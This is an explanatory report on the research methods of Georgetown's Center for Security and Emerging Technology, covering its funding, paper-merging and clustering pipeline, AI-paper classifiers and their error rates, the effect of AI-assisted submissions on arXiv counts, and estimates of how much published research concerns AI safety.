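# CSET's data-driven research methods and the AI questions they can answer

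## What is CSET, and what does it mean by data-driven research?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. It studies artificial intelligence, and to a lesser degree biotechnology, cybersecurity and computer chips, for people who make national security policy. Much of its work starts from large collections of records that other people made for their own purposes, such as scientific papers, patents, job postings, investment deals, Chinese government documents and military purchase notices. Its staff clean, sort and count these records, then publish the counts in reports and on websites.

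### Founding, money and leadership

Georgetown opened the center in early 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Matheny said in Georgetown University's launch announcement, *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*, that demand for policy analysis on AI "has grown much faster than the supply." His founding team included Dewey Murdick, another IARPA veteran, as director of data science, and William Hannas, who had analyzed Chinese science and technology from open sources at the CIA. The center has specialized in large datasets and Chinese-language documents ever since.

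Open Philanthropy set out its reasons for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and "emergent effects," meaning harms, such as an arms race, that no single part of a system produces alone. It also worried that it might be too early to give useful advice, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still "speculative and poorly understood," and that drawing attention to AI as a security matter might bring on regulation too early. Although the founding money came largely out of concern about future events, CSET became known for counting things that had already happened.

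Two more grants followed in 2021, and CSET put its total funding for 2019 through 2025 at more than $100 million. By the end of 2023 Murdick, who had taken over as director, wanted to diversify the funding. The donor list in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reflects that change, as it does not include Open Philanthropy under either name for that year. The largest gifts, of $1 million or more, came from Craig Falls and from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and the defense contractor Leidos gave less than $100,000 each, and the chipmaker Nvidia less than $15,000. Some of these donors sell the technologies that CSET writes about. CSET says it accepts money only from parties who respect its "commitment to intellectual independence." Nvidia's gift is too small to give it much influence, but readers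 of CSET's chip research may still want to know about it.

Helen Toner, a member of CSET's founding team, now leads the center. Before joining CSET, she worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. She replaced Murdick on September 2, 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. The March 2026 annual report still listed her as interim, but her title on CSET's *Our Team* page no longer includes the word.

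### The data team and the translators

CSET grew from two people to 63 full-time staff by 2023, though Toner has since described a 50-person team in an interview with *Fast Company*. Most of the researchers are policy analysts. They work alongside a data team, which maintains nearly 60 datasets. CSET's *Data* page lists twelve people on that team: data scientists, software engineers, research analysts and a translation manager.

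Most of the paper counts come from the Merged Academic Corpus, which holds more than 280 million scholarly articles from five commercial and open platforms. The same article often appears on several platforms, and CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes how the team merges the copies. CSET gives entries a common ID when certain sets of identifiers match, then uses rules of thumb about source quality to choose which version of the details to keep. Licenses prevent CSET from releasing the raw corpus, so outsiders can look up the counts but cannot reproduce them from the same data.

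The translators work more carefully and on a smaller scale. CSET (2023) reported in its five-year review that they had translated 510 documents, mostly Chinese, by the end of 2023 and posted 192 of them publicly, including China's industrial plan "Made in China 2025". Each public translation has notes on the source and on difficult terms, and people outside CSET can request translations. When an analyst needs thousands of documents translated, the data team uses Google's translation software and accepts rough translations.

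Since 2022, CSET has put its data tools on a free public platform, the Emerging Technology Observatory. The platform's front page currently lists eight tools. They include the Map of Science, which displays groups of related papers; a Research Almanac of publication trends; the workforce tool PATHWISE; and AGORA, a collection of AI laws and standards.

In CSET's data-driven research, an analyst starts with a policy question, and data scientists find records that bear on it. A model or a set of search terms picks out the relevant records, somebody counts them, and the analyst interprets the count. CSET describes its aim more generally, as exposing its assumptions and following the data, but almost any research group would say the same. The observatory also publishes a page of documentation for each tool, including its known weaknesses, so readers can judge the practice. Some of CSET's work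 is not data-driven in this sense, including testimony, commentary and expert meetings, such as a closed-door workshop in 2025 on the automation of AI research.

In the annual report, Toner set four priorities for 2026: the US and Chinese technology sectors, the US government's use of AI for national security, the security and governance of the most advanced AI, and Project ATLAS. Of these, ATLAS changes CSET's research method. It uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to extract metadata from research papers, such as who wrote them and where those people work. It also uses the models to describe areas of science and spot new ones. Google.org gave $2 million for the work, according to CSET's announcement, *Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology Awarded $2M Google.org Funding*. The planned outputs on CSET's *Project Atlas* page are a Map of Patents, which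 is already online, and new methods for predicting which research areas will grow.

Many tools assign a paper to a country by its authors' employers, but some papers in the corpus have no employer listed. Better metadata would help close this gap. A language model might fill in the missing employers, but it might also get them wrong, so ATLAS will need the same error checks as the older methods.

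### Some measurement terms

An indicator is a number that people use to track something harder to observe. For example, nobody can count discoveries in progress, so people use the number of papers published per year, which anyone with a database can count, as an indicator of scientific activity.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one wants to know. For example, RAND, a US research organization, wanted to know how many organizations in a country work at the frontier of a given field. As a proxy, it added the number of organizations with at least one patent in the field to the number with at least one scientific publication. This proxy is reasonable but slightly inaccurate, since by this definition the sum counts a university with one patent and one paper twice and leaves out a secretive company with neither.

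Construct validity is how far a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. A spelling test has high construct validity for spelling but low construct validity for writing talent. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* applies the idea, though not the term, to research output, the measure CSET uses most. It warns that research output is not the same as technology leadership, especially in fields where armies or companies do much of the work and publish little of it.

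A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a trained model that sorts items into categories. CSET has trained classifiers to identify papers relevant to topics such as cybersecurity or chip design.

Classifiers make two kinds of mistakes: they flag items that don't belong, and they miss items that do. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) used characteristic phrases to find AI papers. A hand check of 100 flagged papers found 14 in core AI fields, 69 that applied AI to something else, and 17 that did not belong, so precision was 0.83. Recall is the share of correct items that the method flags. The researchers tested it on another 100 papers that were already filed under AI categories on the preprint server arXiv. If the method had caught 80 of them, recall would have been 0.80.

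The two numbers together allow a correction to any raw count:

true count = flagged items × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 papers with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.80. It flags 830 of them correctly, and those are 80 percent of the papers it should have found, so the true number is about 1,038. The total is close because the wrongly flagged papers nearly offset the missed ones. These errors may not cancel in a comparison between countries, because a classifier can be more accurate on one country's papers than on another's.

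### A test in four questions

The later sections ask the same four questions about each kind of record. The questions come from this report, not CSET, though they overlap with some of the cautions CSET has published.

1. Does the event in question leave a record?
2. Is the record public?
3. Does it track the thing one is asking about?
4. Will that relation still hold in the period one is asking about?

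The order matters because there is no point in asking what a record tracks if nobody can see it. The fourth question is there because a count that has tracked its target well for years can stop doing so when people change their behavior, for instance when companies that used to publish start keeping their results secret.

Take an easy case: which country publishes most on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video? Publishing a paper creates the record, so the first answer is yes. The papers are public, and although the merged corpus is closed, the Emerging Technology Observatory posts the totals in its Research Almanac. These are the three largest producers for 2019 to 2024:

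| Country | Articles | Growth over the period | Citations per article | Articles among the most-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 201,008 | 101% | 25.2 | 25,365 |
| India | 72,292 | 164% | 11.2 | 3,658 |
| United States | 62,601 | 25% | 45.6 | 11,242 |

On the third question, China is first. The count very nearly answers the question directly, because the question is about publishing and the Almanac counts publications. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes the remaining sources of error. The Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and adding the Chinese-language work this leaves out would almost certainly widen China's lead. The Almanac also gives every country on a paper full credit, so a paper with one author in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. Splitting the credit would lower every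 country's total, but China would fall behind the United States only if Chinese institutions earned, on average, less than a third of the credit for the papers that list them. For classifier error to reverse the ranking, it would have to inflate China's count relative to the United States' by a factor of about three.

Second place is much less certain, because India leads the United States by only 15 percent. If the classifier had a precision of 0.80 on Indian papers and 0.93 on American ones, with equal recall, the corrected totals would be about 57,800 for India and 58,200 for the United States, which would put the United States second. Those precision figures are invented, but differences of that size are plausible, and the observatory asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

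The fourth question is easy to answer for 2019 to 2024, because those years are over. Answering it for 2027 requires a forecast. It is fairly safe to predict that China will rank first, because its total is more than three times that of the United States and has been growing faster.

Asking instead which country *leads* in computer vision relies on the same records but makes the third answer much worse. About 18 percent of the American papers are among the most cited, against 13 percent of the Chinese and 5 percent of the Indian ones, yet China has more than twice as many of these papers as the United States. Citations also only describe papers, so the table leaves out an army's targeting software or a company's unpublished camera system. The observatory says it cannot know how much hidden research of this sort exists. The fourth question becomes hard as well if we ask who will lead in 2030.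 A company that published its vision research in 2022 may have stopped by then, and its country's count would fall while its technology improved.

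## How does the Map of Science sort papers into research clusters?

The Map of Science uses an algorithm to divide the scientific literature into nearly 92,000 research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another and use similar wording. The clusters get their subject labels afterwards, so an analyst can find a line of research, such as predicting air quality with machine learning, without knowing its name in advance. The Research Almanac, which supplied the computer vision figures, instead starts with a subject and counts the papers in it.

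The map shows each cluster as a dot. Bigger dots represent clusters that have gained more papers in the past five years, and dots sit close together when there are many links between their clusters' papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) warns that the layout is only approximate, because an exact one would need thousands of dimensions.

### Merging the databases

The papers come from the Merged Academic Corpus, whose five sources are The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and Papers with Code. To match copies that differ slightly, software first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. Under the rules that the Emerging Technology Observatory has published, it then treats two records as the same article if any of these is true:

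- They share at least two of four items: title, abstract, list of references, and DOI (the permanent code that publishers give an article).
- They share one of those four items, plus either the publication year or the authors' last names.
- They have the same year, and a fuzzy comparison finds their titles and abstracts almost identical.

CSET's data team chose these rules by testing several versions on pairs of records that people had already marked as true or false duplicates. The team excludes records from matching if their title, abstract or DOI appears more than ten times, since a title like "Editorial" would otherwise merge many unrelated items. If one database lists a paper in Chinese and another lists it in English, only the references or the DOI can link the two records, and without them the corpus counts the paper twice.

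### Finding the clusters

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, described the original clustering method, and much of it survives in the current one. They treated papers as points and citations as links. At first they kept only the 55 million papers that cited at least one other paper and had at least one citation themselves, which gave a network of 1.4 billion links. They then ran the Leiden algorithm, a standard tool for finding groups in networks. It searches for a division with high modularity:

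modularity = share of links inside clusters − share expected if the links fell at random

Suppose papers A, B and C are all linked to one another by citations, as are D, E and F, and one more link joins C to D, for a total of seven links. If the clusters are ABC and DEF, six of the seven links fall inside them (0.86). If the links were placed at random, with each paper keeping the same number, half would be expected to fall inside. Modularity is the difference between these two shares, 0.36. Moving C into the other cluster leaves five links inside (0.71) and raises the random share to 0.59, so modularity drops to 0.12. Putting all six papers in one cluster gives a modularity of zero, because every link would fall inside it even at random.

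No computer can try every way of dividing 55 million papers, so the Leiden algorithm improves a grouping step by step. It starts with each paper in its own group, moves papers between groups when a move improves the score, then treats each group as a single point and repeats. The order of the moves is partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce different clusters. A resolution setting controls the size of the groups. The researchers tried 20 values and kept the one whose average cluster size was closest to their target of several hundred papers, so the typical cluster size reflects their choice more than any fact about science.

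The chosen run produced 224,000 clusters, ranging in size from two papers to more than 20,000. The team dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers, because these were noisy and changed from run to run, which left 126,915. It then placed the leftover papers, along with those that had references or citations but not both, in the cluster they had the most links to. A first pass placed 41 million papers and a second pass placed 9 million. About 4 million papers were not placed because their links were too weak.

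To check the clustering, the researchers reran it from ten random starting points and found almost the same modularity each time, 0.183 on average. They also looked at review articles, which survey a topic and cite heavily. On average, 24 percent of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review, and this figure also barely changed between runs. The overall quality is therefore steady, but a topic as defined by a review article usually spreads over several clusters. The researchers warn of this, using autonomous ground vehicles as an example.

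Averages can also stay steady while the results behind them vary a lot. When the team tested its growth forecasts on maps generated from different seeds, accuracy for AI clusters varied widely, mainly because those clusters contained different papers each time.

### The December 2025 rebuild

Clustering papers by citations alone sometimes groups unrelated ones together. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* gave this as the reason for a new method that also links papers with similar text. A multilingual language model turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and papers with similar wording get similar numbers. The software combines the text and citation links into one network, then uses the Leiden algorithm to group the papers into clusters. About half of the articles in the corpus have no abstract in any language, so their text links depend on their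 titles alone.

The current pipeline has two protections against unstable results. It ignores links that make the clusters change a lot from one run to the next. It also leaves many papers out of the main calculation. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a paper takes part only if it meets one of these conditions:

- It cites at least ten other articles and is more than four years old.
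- It cites at least one article, has at least one citation, and is more than 1,000 days old.

The algorithm then runs again on what remains. Clusters with fewer than 50 papers dissolve as before, and every paper left out earlier joins the cluster it is most strongly connected to.

The age limits strongly affect how AI research is clustered. A rebuild in December 2025 could not have used papers published after about March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, to set cluster boundaries. Newer papers joined clusters defined by older ones. A line of research that began in 2024 may have thousands of papers by now but still no cluster of its own, in which case its papers are in the clusters of the most closely related research.

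Until April 2026, users had to work out what a cluster was about from its keywords and leading papers. Now Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a title and a short summary for each cluster, based on its main fields, its extracted keywords and the titles of its ten most central papers. A second prompt checks the output and rewords it to keep it neutral and short, and staff check a subset of clusters for invented content. The observatory says invented content could remain in the other clusters, and it gives no error rate. The model is not given the papers' abstracts, so even an accurate summary is based on ten titles and a handful of keywords from a cluster that may hold hundreds of papers. The summaries are useful for finding a cluster, but an analyst should read some of its papers before relying on them.

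### How much of the literature reaches the map?

Rahkovsky and colleagues published counts, in millions, for each stage of the 2021 process. A document with titles in two languages appears in both columns.

| Stage | All | English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the source databases | 382.8 | 307.1 | 72.1 | 13.0 |
| Unique documents | 237.6 | 159.9 | 33.5 | 12.1 |
| Articles with a reference or a citation | 108.9 | 93.7 | 14.1 | 0.5 |
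| Articles with both | 54.7 | 51.6 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Articles in a cluster | 104.9 | 92.0 | 11.4 | 0.5 |
| Clustered share of unique documents | 44% | 58% | 34% | 4% |

Removing duplicates eliminated 145 million records. Another 129 million documents then dropped out, mainly because the databases showed no references or citations for them. Over the whole process, Chinese-language documents fell from 33.5 million to 11.4 million, and Japanese-language documents fell from 12.1 million to 0.5 million.

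Only the articles with both references and citations determined the cluster boundaries. Of these, 94 percent had English titles and 7 percent had Chinese titles. Chinese titles were about twice as common among unique documents.

Rahkovsky and colleagues think that most of the missing Japanese documents probably were not scientific articles, since nearly all lacked both citations and a recorded country. But the databases are worse at linking references in papers that are not in English. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals, came without citation links, so the team had to build them by matching references to titles. The team matched about half of the non-Chinese references, compared with roughly three quarters in Web of Science, a mostly English-language database. In the data, a genuine article whose references the software failed to match looks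 the same as a brochure that had none.

Most of the difference disappears when papers are compared by their authors' country instead of by language. Of the unique documents with a Chinese affiliation, 84 percent were placed in a cluster, compared with 82 percent for Japan and 80 percent for the United States. This is reassuring for papers with good records, but the comparison leaves out the 158 million unique documents with no recorded country, including most of the Japanese-language ones. Even among the clustered papers, 40.6 million had no country, so a cluster's national shares described only about six papers in ten.

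Since these figures were produced, CSET has lost access to the Chinese database, so papers that appear only in China-based journals are now missing before clustering begins. But text similarity may bring slightly more of the remaining papers into clusters, because a paper with no readable references can now join one through its title.

### Which papers count as AI?

To find AI clusters, CSET first has to decide which papers are about AI. The publisher Elsevier once tried using keywords. It collected 800,000 candidate terms from patents, textbooks, news and other sources, cut them to 797, and found that outside experts could not agree on a common set.

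In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) identified AI papers using labels that researchers had already chosen. Authors who post a paper on arXiv pick categories for it, and editors review their choices. The CSET team counted a paper as AI if it was in any of six categories: artificial intelligence, language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. The team then trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it belonged to any of these categories.

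On arXiv papers not used in training, SciBERT had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85. CSET's 2019 list of 100 keywords had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.43, so it missed more than half of the AI papers. The list worked best on papers from 2019 and got steadily worse for earlier years, when researchers used different words. A classifier also becomes outdated, but the team can retrain it whenever arXiv has new labeled papers. CSET has since retrained using a newer model, SPECTER, which raised precision to 0.89 and recall to 0.87.

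All of these scores come from arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. Most of the corpus has no expert labels, so Dunham and colleagues had to use indirect checks for those papers. For example, one of their models correctly flagged 96 percent of the articles in the *Journal of AI Research* as AI papers.

The classifier also needs English text, so the 2021 map used a keyword search for papers in Chinese. CSET still recommended this combination two years later, while acknowledging that it had not directly tested the Chinese search on Chinese papers. Since the English keywords did so badly, the lack of testing is a serious gap in any count of Chinese AI research that uses the method.

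In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) measured how much the choice of method matters by running four methods on 72.6 million publications from 2010 onward. The first was a keyword search with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. The second, "fields of study", compares a paper's text with Wikipedia articles about each field. The third was the arXiv-trained classifier, and the fourth took every paper in any cluster where most papers appeared to be about AI. They also checked how many papers from leading AI conferences each method found.

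| Method | AI papers found | With a Chinese institution | With a US institution | Conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 44% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 81% |
| Map clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 76% |

Fields of study and the arXiv classifier flagged almost the same number of papers, yet only 56 percent of the papers on either list are also on the other. Of the 5 million papers that at least one method flagged, all four flagged only 595,000. The classifier did best on conference papers, but it had an advantage because its training data included many of them.

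China publishes many more papers than the United States by any of these methods, but the size of its lead is less certain. The ratio is about 3.4 Chinese papers for every American one with keywords, and 2.7 with the classifier or the clusters. It is therefore fairly safe to say that China publishes more, but an apparent increase in the ratio from 2.7 to 3.4 could be due entirely to a change of method.

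Most clusters contain a mixture of papers, so labeling one as AI requires choosing a minimum share of AI papers. Rahkovsky and colleagues required more than half and found 600 active AI clusters. The map's current filter requires only 10 percent, counting papers from the past five years. In a 2021 analysis, CSET found that 47 percent of the clusters it examined had at least one AI paper, but in most of those, AI papers made up 5 percent or less. It suggested treating a share of 10 to 25 percent as cross-disciplinary research and anything above 50 percent as advanced AI research. By that standard, a cluster of medical papers on detecting skin cancer in photographs was advanced AI research. A higher threshold tends to leave only computer science, while a lower one brings in more fields that use AI as a tool.

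Language models now do some of the labeling. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained a classifier on labels from GPT, and it reached 82 percent accuracy, nine points above the arXiv-trained classifier. To find research on developing large language models, CSET has Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize each AI paper in a sentence and then decide from the summary whether the paper qualifies. This method needs no training set. On hand-labeled papers, its precision was 0.88 and it missed no relevant papers. By late 2024, it had found 58,764 papers. CSET has kept checking these methods against human labels, and it should repeat the checks whenever it changes the model, since a new model may classify papers differently.

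### What the map cannot show

New papers join the map's existing clusters as they appear, but clusters do not split or merge until the team recalculates everything. The dates of a cluster's papers show how fast it has grown, but the map cannot show how a field broke into specialties over the past decade or which older field a new one came from.

Clusters in old and new maps can't always be compared directly. Clusters received new ID numbers in August 2021, and those from December 2025 do not correspond one-to-one with their predecessors. A list of interesting clusters saved in 2024 is now useful mainly for its paper titles. The number of clusters also fell from more than 120,000 to nearly 92,000 after the rebuild, but this reflects the new method rather than a decline in the variety of science.

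Recent data are also incomplete because databases take time to add papers and their details. The observatory advises caution with data from the latest one to two years, which in AI can cover most of the period a policymaker is asking about. A new cluster may be small because few people work on the subject or because the databases have not yet added all of its papers.

Like the Almanac, the map leaves out unpublished work, so a cluster may shrink only because companies have stopped publishing.

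### What the flood of AI-assisted papers does to the counts

Paper counts are useful only if a paper represents roughly the same amount of research each year. AI tools are weakening that link between papers and research. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10 percent a year for the first eight years and about 40 percent a year for the next two. Had the earlier rate continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026.

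Some of the roughly 15,600 extra submissions probably report research that would otherwise have taken longer or never happened, because AI also speeds up programming and data analysis. But arXiv has complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. A split study is counted as several studies, and the matching software will not correct this because the pieces have different titles and abstracts.

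The surge is also uneven. Gault wrote that computer science submissions had grown sixfold in two years, while Avasthi (2026) gave the same figure for arXiv's AI category alone. The narrower claim fits the totals better, because total submissions only doubled, and computer science could have grown sixfold only if it made up about a fifth of them or less in 2024. Either way, AI is growing much faster than the rest of arXiv, so its share of the world's papers, the kind of share the map's growth forecasts use, will rise even if the underlying research does not.

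On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions. The blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and expected members of large groups to take turns submitting. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). About 21,000 people submitting two papers each could reach that total.

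Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science on arXiv depend on how much time its volunteer moderators have, rather than on how much science people do. This would be a problem for anyone counting papers, because a flat count could mean either that research had leveled off or that the moderators were busy. The October record suggests the cap isn't reducing the total yet, but it may still be limiting the most prolific submitters, who could send their papers elsewhere.

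SocArXiv, a separate server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI in November 2025 to relieve its moderators and write a new policy. Its director, Cohen (2026), said the pause lasted about three months. The pause would cause a dip that winter in a chart of AI papers on SocArXiv, regardless of how much research people were doing.

The computer vision totals for 2019 to 2024 mostly predate the surge. Later totals will need more care, and they will keep changing for a year or two because the databases lag. Counting only highly cited papers should filter out many papers with little substance, but AI-written papers also cite other papers and so raise their citation counts.

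For now, the surge affects the size of the map's clusters but not their boundaries. A paper from September 2026 will be too young to influence a rebuild until about June 2029, and at that point it will also need a citation from another paper. A little over a year later, a list of ten references will be enough instead. If an author splits one study into four papers that cite one another, those papers will easily meet the citation requirement.

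## What can paper counts say about AI safety research?

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from behaving in ways people did not intend. Researchers have tried several times to estimate its share of the papers they searched, and their estimates range from under 1 percent to more than 12 percent. They searched different literatures and disagreed about what counts as safety.

### CSET's first attempt

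*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), CSET's first count of AI safety papers, used the Map of Science to look for three kinds of research. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in some circumstances, for instance when someone tampers with the input. Interpretability researchers try to make sense of the numbers inside a model. In reward learning, a system works out its goal by watching or asking people, so programmers do not have to write it down.

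Toner and Acharya began with keywords such as "adversarial example", "transparency" and "corrigibility". They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and dropped the clusters on subjects like spelling correction and health records, which left 13. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of these and dropped any cluster where fewer than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

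| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
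| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behavior and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points. Two clusters have two figures because the main text and the appendix differ. The total is between 12,400 and 12,700 relevant papers, depending on which figures are used.

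The 40 percent cutoff made little difference either. The five rejected clusters scored between 12 and 28 percent and together held only about 530 relevant papers. Toner and Acharya thought many more relevant papers were probably scattered through clusters their search never reached, such as general work on reinforcement learning, but they had no estimate of how many.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a system fail, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a computer read it as a speed limit sign. The cluster of papers about them made up 72 percent of the robustness papers and 29 percent of all papers in the study. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the topic's prestige had drawn researchers away from related problems. They were also unsure how well reward learning fit under "safety", since much of that work seemed meant to make robots more responsive to individual users.

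An appendix describes one more cluster, a mixture of 1,268 papers and books on the risks and future of AI, about 41 percent of them relevant. CSET left it off the main list because, by its measure, fewer than half of the cluster's papers were about AI. The cluster's most cited items included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so the count of AI safety research left out one of the field's best-known papers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016, turned worries about advanced AI into problems for engineers to work on.

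The eight clusters held 0.8 percent of the 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI, so Toner and Acharya suggested that safety might be less than 1 percent of AI research. Nobody can update that figure by following the same clusters, because they no longer existed after the map's August 2021 update, before the study came out. Toner and Acharya listed the closest match for each one, but the December 2025 rebuild replaced those too.

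### A definition and a classifier

For the Research Almanac, ETO wrote a definition of AI safety research and trained a classifier to apply it to individual papers. Under this definition, safety research is about making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. ETO deliberately made the definition broad to cover most of the ways people use the term.

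| Usually counts | Usually does not count |
|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar or malicious inputs | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explaining what a model does | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Arguments about what fairness or ethics requires |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their data | Using AI against other dangers, such as crime |
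| Monitoring, control and testing in deployment | Research agendas and studies of the field itself |
| Training for users and developers | Most public policy research |

ETO counts a method for removing racial bias from a credit-scoring system as AI safety research, but not a paper on how AI might eventually destabilize governments, because it includes only the direct effects of a system. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably be excluded because it is a research agenda, although much of the work it inspired would be included. Someone using the Almanac to find out how many people are working on AI risk in any form would therefore miss a good deal of that work and pick up many papers that have little to do with AI risk.

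To train the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labeled each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75 percent of the time. That is low for a yes-or-no question, and it limits how accurate any classifier trained on these labels can be.

The Emerging Technology Observatory then wrote 83 simple rules for guessing whether a paper was about safety. Most looked for keywords, text patterns or dates, and 14 used groups of papers with similar wording. The Observatory used the rules to assign rough labels to a larger set of papers, including 15,000 that nobody had read, and trained the final model on those labels. On papers held back for checking, the model had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.80.

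ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the classifier flagged about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 through 2023, or about 2 percent of AI research. The annual number of safety papers grew 312 percent over that period. The formula from the first section corrects the total slightly, to about 41,200.

The true error could be much larger, because ETO tested the classifier on a set with an unusually high share of safety papers. Some of the labeled papers came from safety-related conferences and workshops, and ETO's published scores imply that roughly 30 percent of the test papers were about safety, compared with about 2 percent of all AI papers. Across AI research as a whole, the classifier therefore has far more chances to flag an irrelevant paper. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of all AI papers, about half of the 45,000 would not be about safety.

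The Emerging Technology Observatory applies the same classifier to OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and releases the results as a separate dataset, so outsiders can examine some of this.

### Why did the American count fall?

ETO has published these figures for three overlapping periods. The oldest come from *The state of global AI safety research* and the newest from the current tables of the ETO Almanac. A tilde marks figures calculated from the published shares.

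| Years covered | Safety papers | US share | US papers | China share | Chinese papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | ~12,000 | 12% | ~3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | ~13,500 | 12% | ~5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | ~56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

The current Almanac reports that annual US output of safety research grew 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, so the apparent decline between the last two rows can't describe the same set of papers.

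The two periods share the years 2019 to 2023, so moving from one to the other only removes 2018 and adds 2024. If world output grew steadily at the rate ETO reported, about 3,300 of the 45,000 papers were from 2018. Suppose that as many as half of those were American:

13,500 − 1,650 = 11,850

Even without papers from 2024, that is about the current US total. But a total of 11,829 with steady growth of 66 percent implies about 2,500 American papers in 2024. The new total should therefore have been around 14,350, roughly 2,500 more than it is. The published shares are rounded, which could make the gap almost 1,000 papers larger or smaller but can't close it. Papers that the databases added late would only have raised the count, so the measuring method must have changed.

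The most likely cause is a change to the Merged Academic Corpus, described in ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. CSET used to rely mainly on its data suppliers for authors' affiliations. It now runs the raw affiliations through its own matching software, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. ETO warned that "some publication counts have gone down with this update" because of the corrections. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the new affiliation data.

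The same update made two other changes, but neither explains the drop as well as the corrected affiliations do. CSET removed the Web of Science database, and with it about 7 percent of the corpus's publications, but ETO found the loss fairly even across regions, and 7 percent of 13,500 papers is under 1,000. CSET also revised its classification of research fields, but the safety label comes from a separate classifier. It is still unclear, though, why correcting affiliations would cut the American total so much and leave China's share at 12 percent. The corrections also can't explain the fall in the US share from 40 to 30 percent, which came before the update.

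Missing affiliations also complicate the shares. The ten countries with the most papers account for at most 57 percent of the current total. For other countries to supply the rest, at least 27 of them would each have to publish about as much as Japan, which is tenth with 931 papers. More likely, thousands of papers have no recorded country. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts these papers in the worldwide total but credits them to no country, so 21 percent understates the American share of papers whose origin is known.

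Comparisons within one edition are safer. In the current edition, the United States has 1.7 times as many safety papers as China, and 1.8 times as many among the most cited tenth. But China's annual output grew 365 percent. If output grew steadily in both countries, American authors published about 2,500 safety papers in 2024 and Chinese authors about 2,100, a much narrower gap than in the six-year totals.

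### Counts from conferences

Other researchers have counted papers at the main AI conferences, where reviewers have already filtered the work, instead of using large databases. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences from their titles and abstracts. The share about safety rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. A separate 2026 count, limited to the three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), put the share at 0.3 percent in 2019 and 8.3 percent in 2026.

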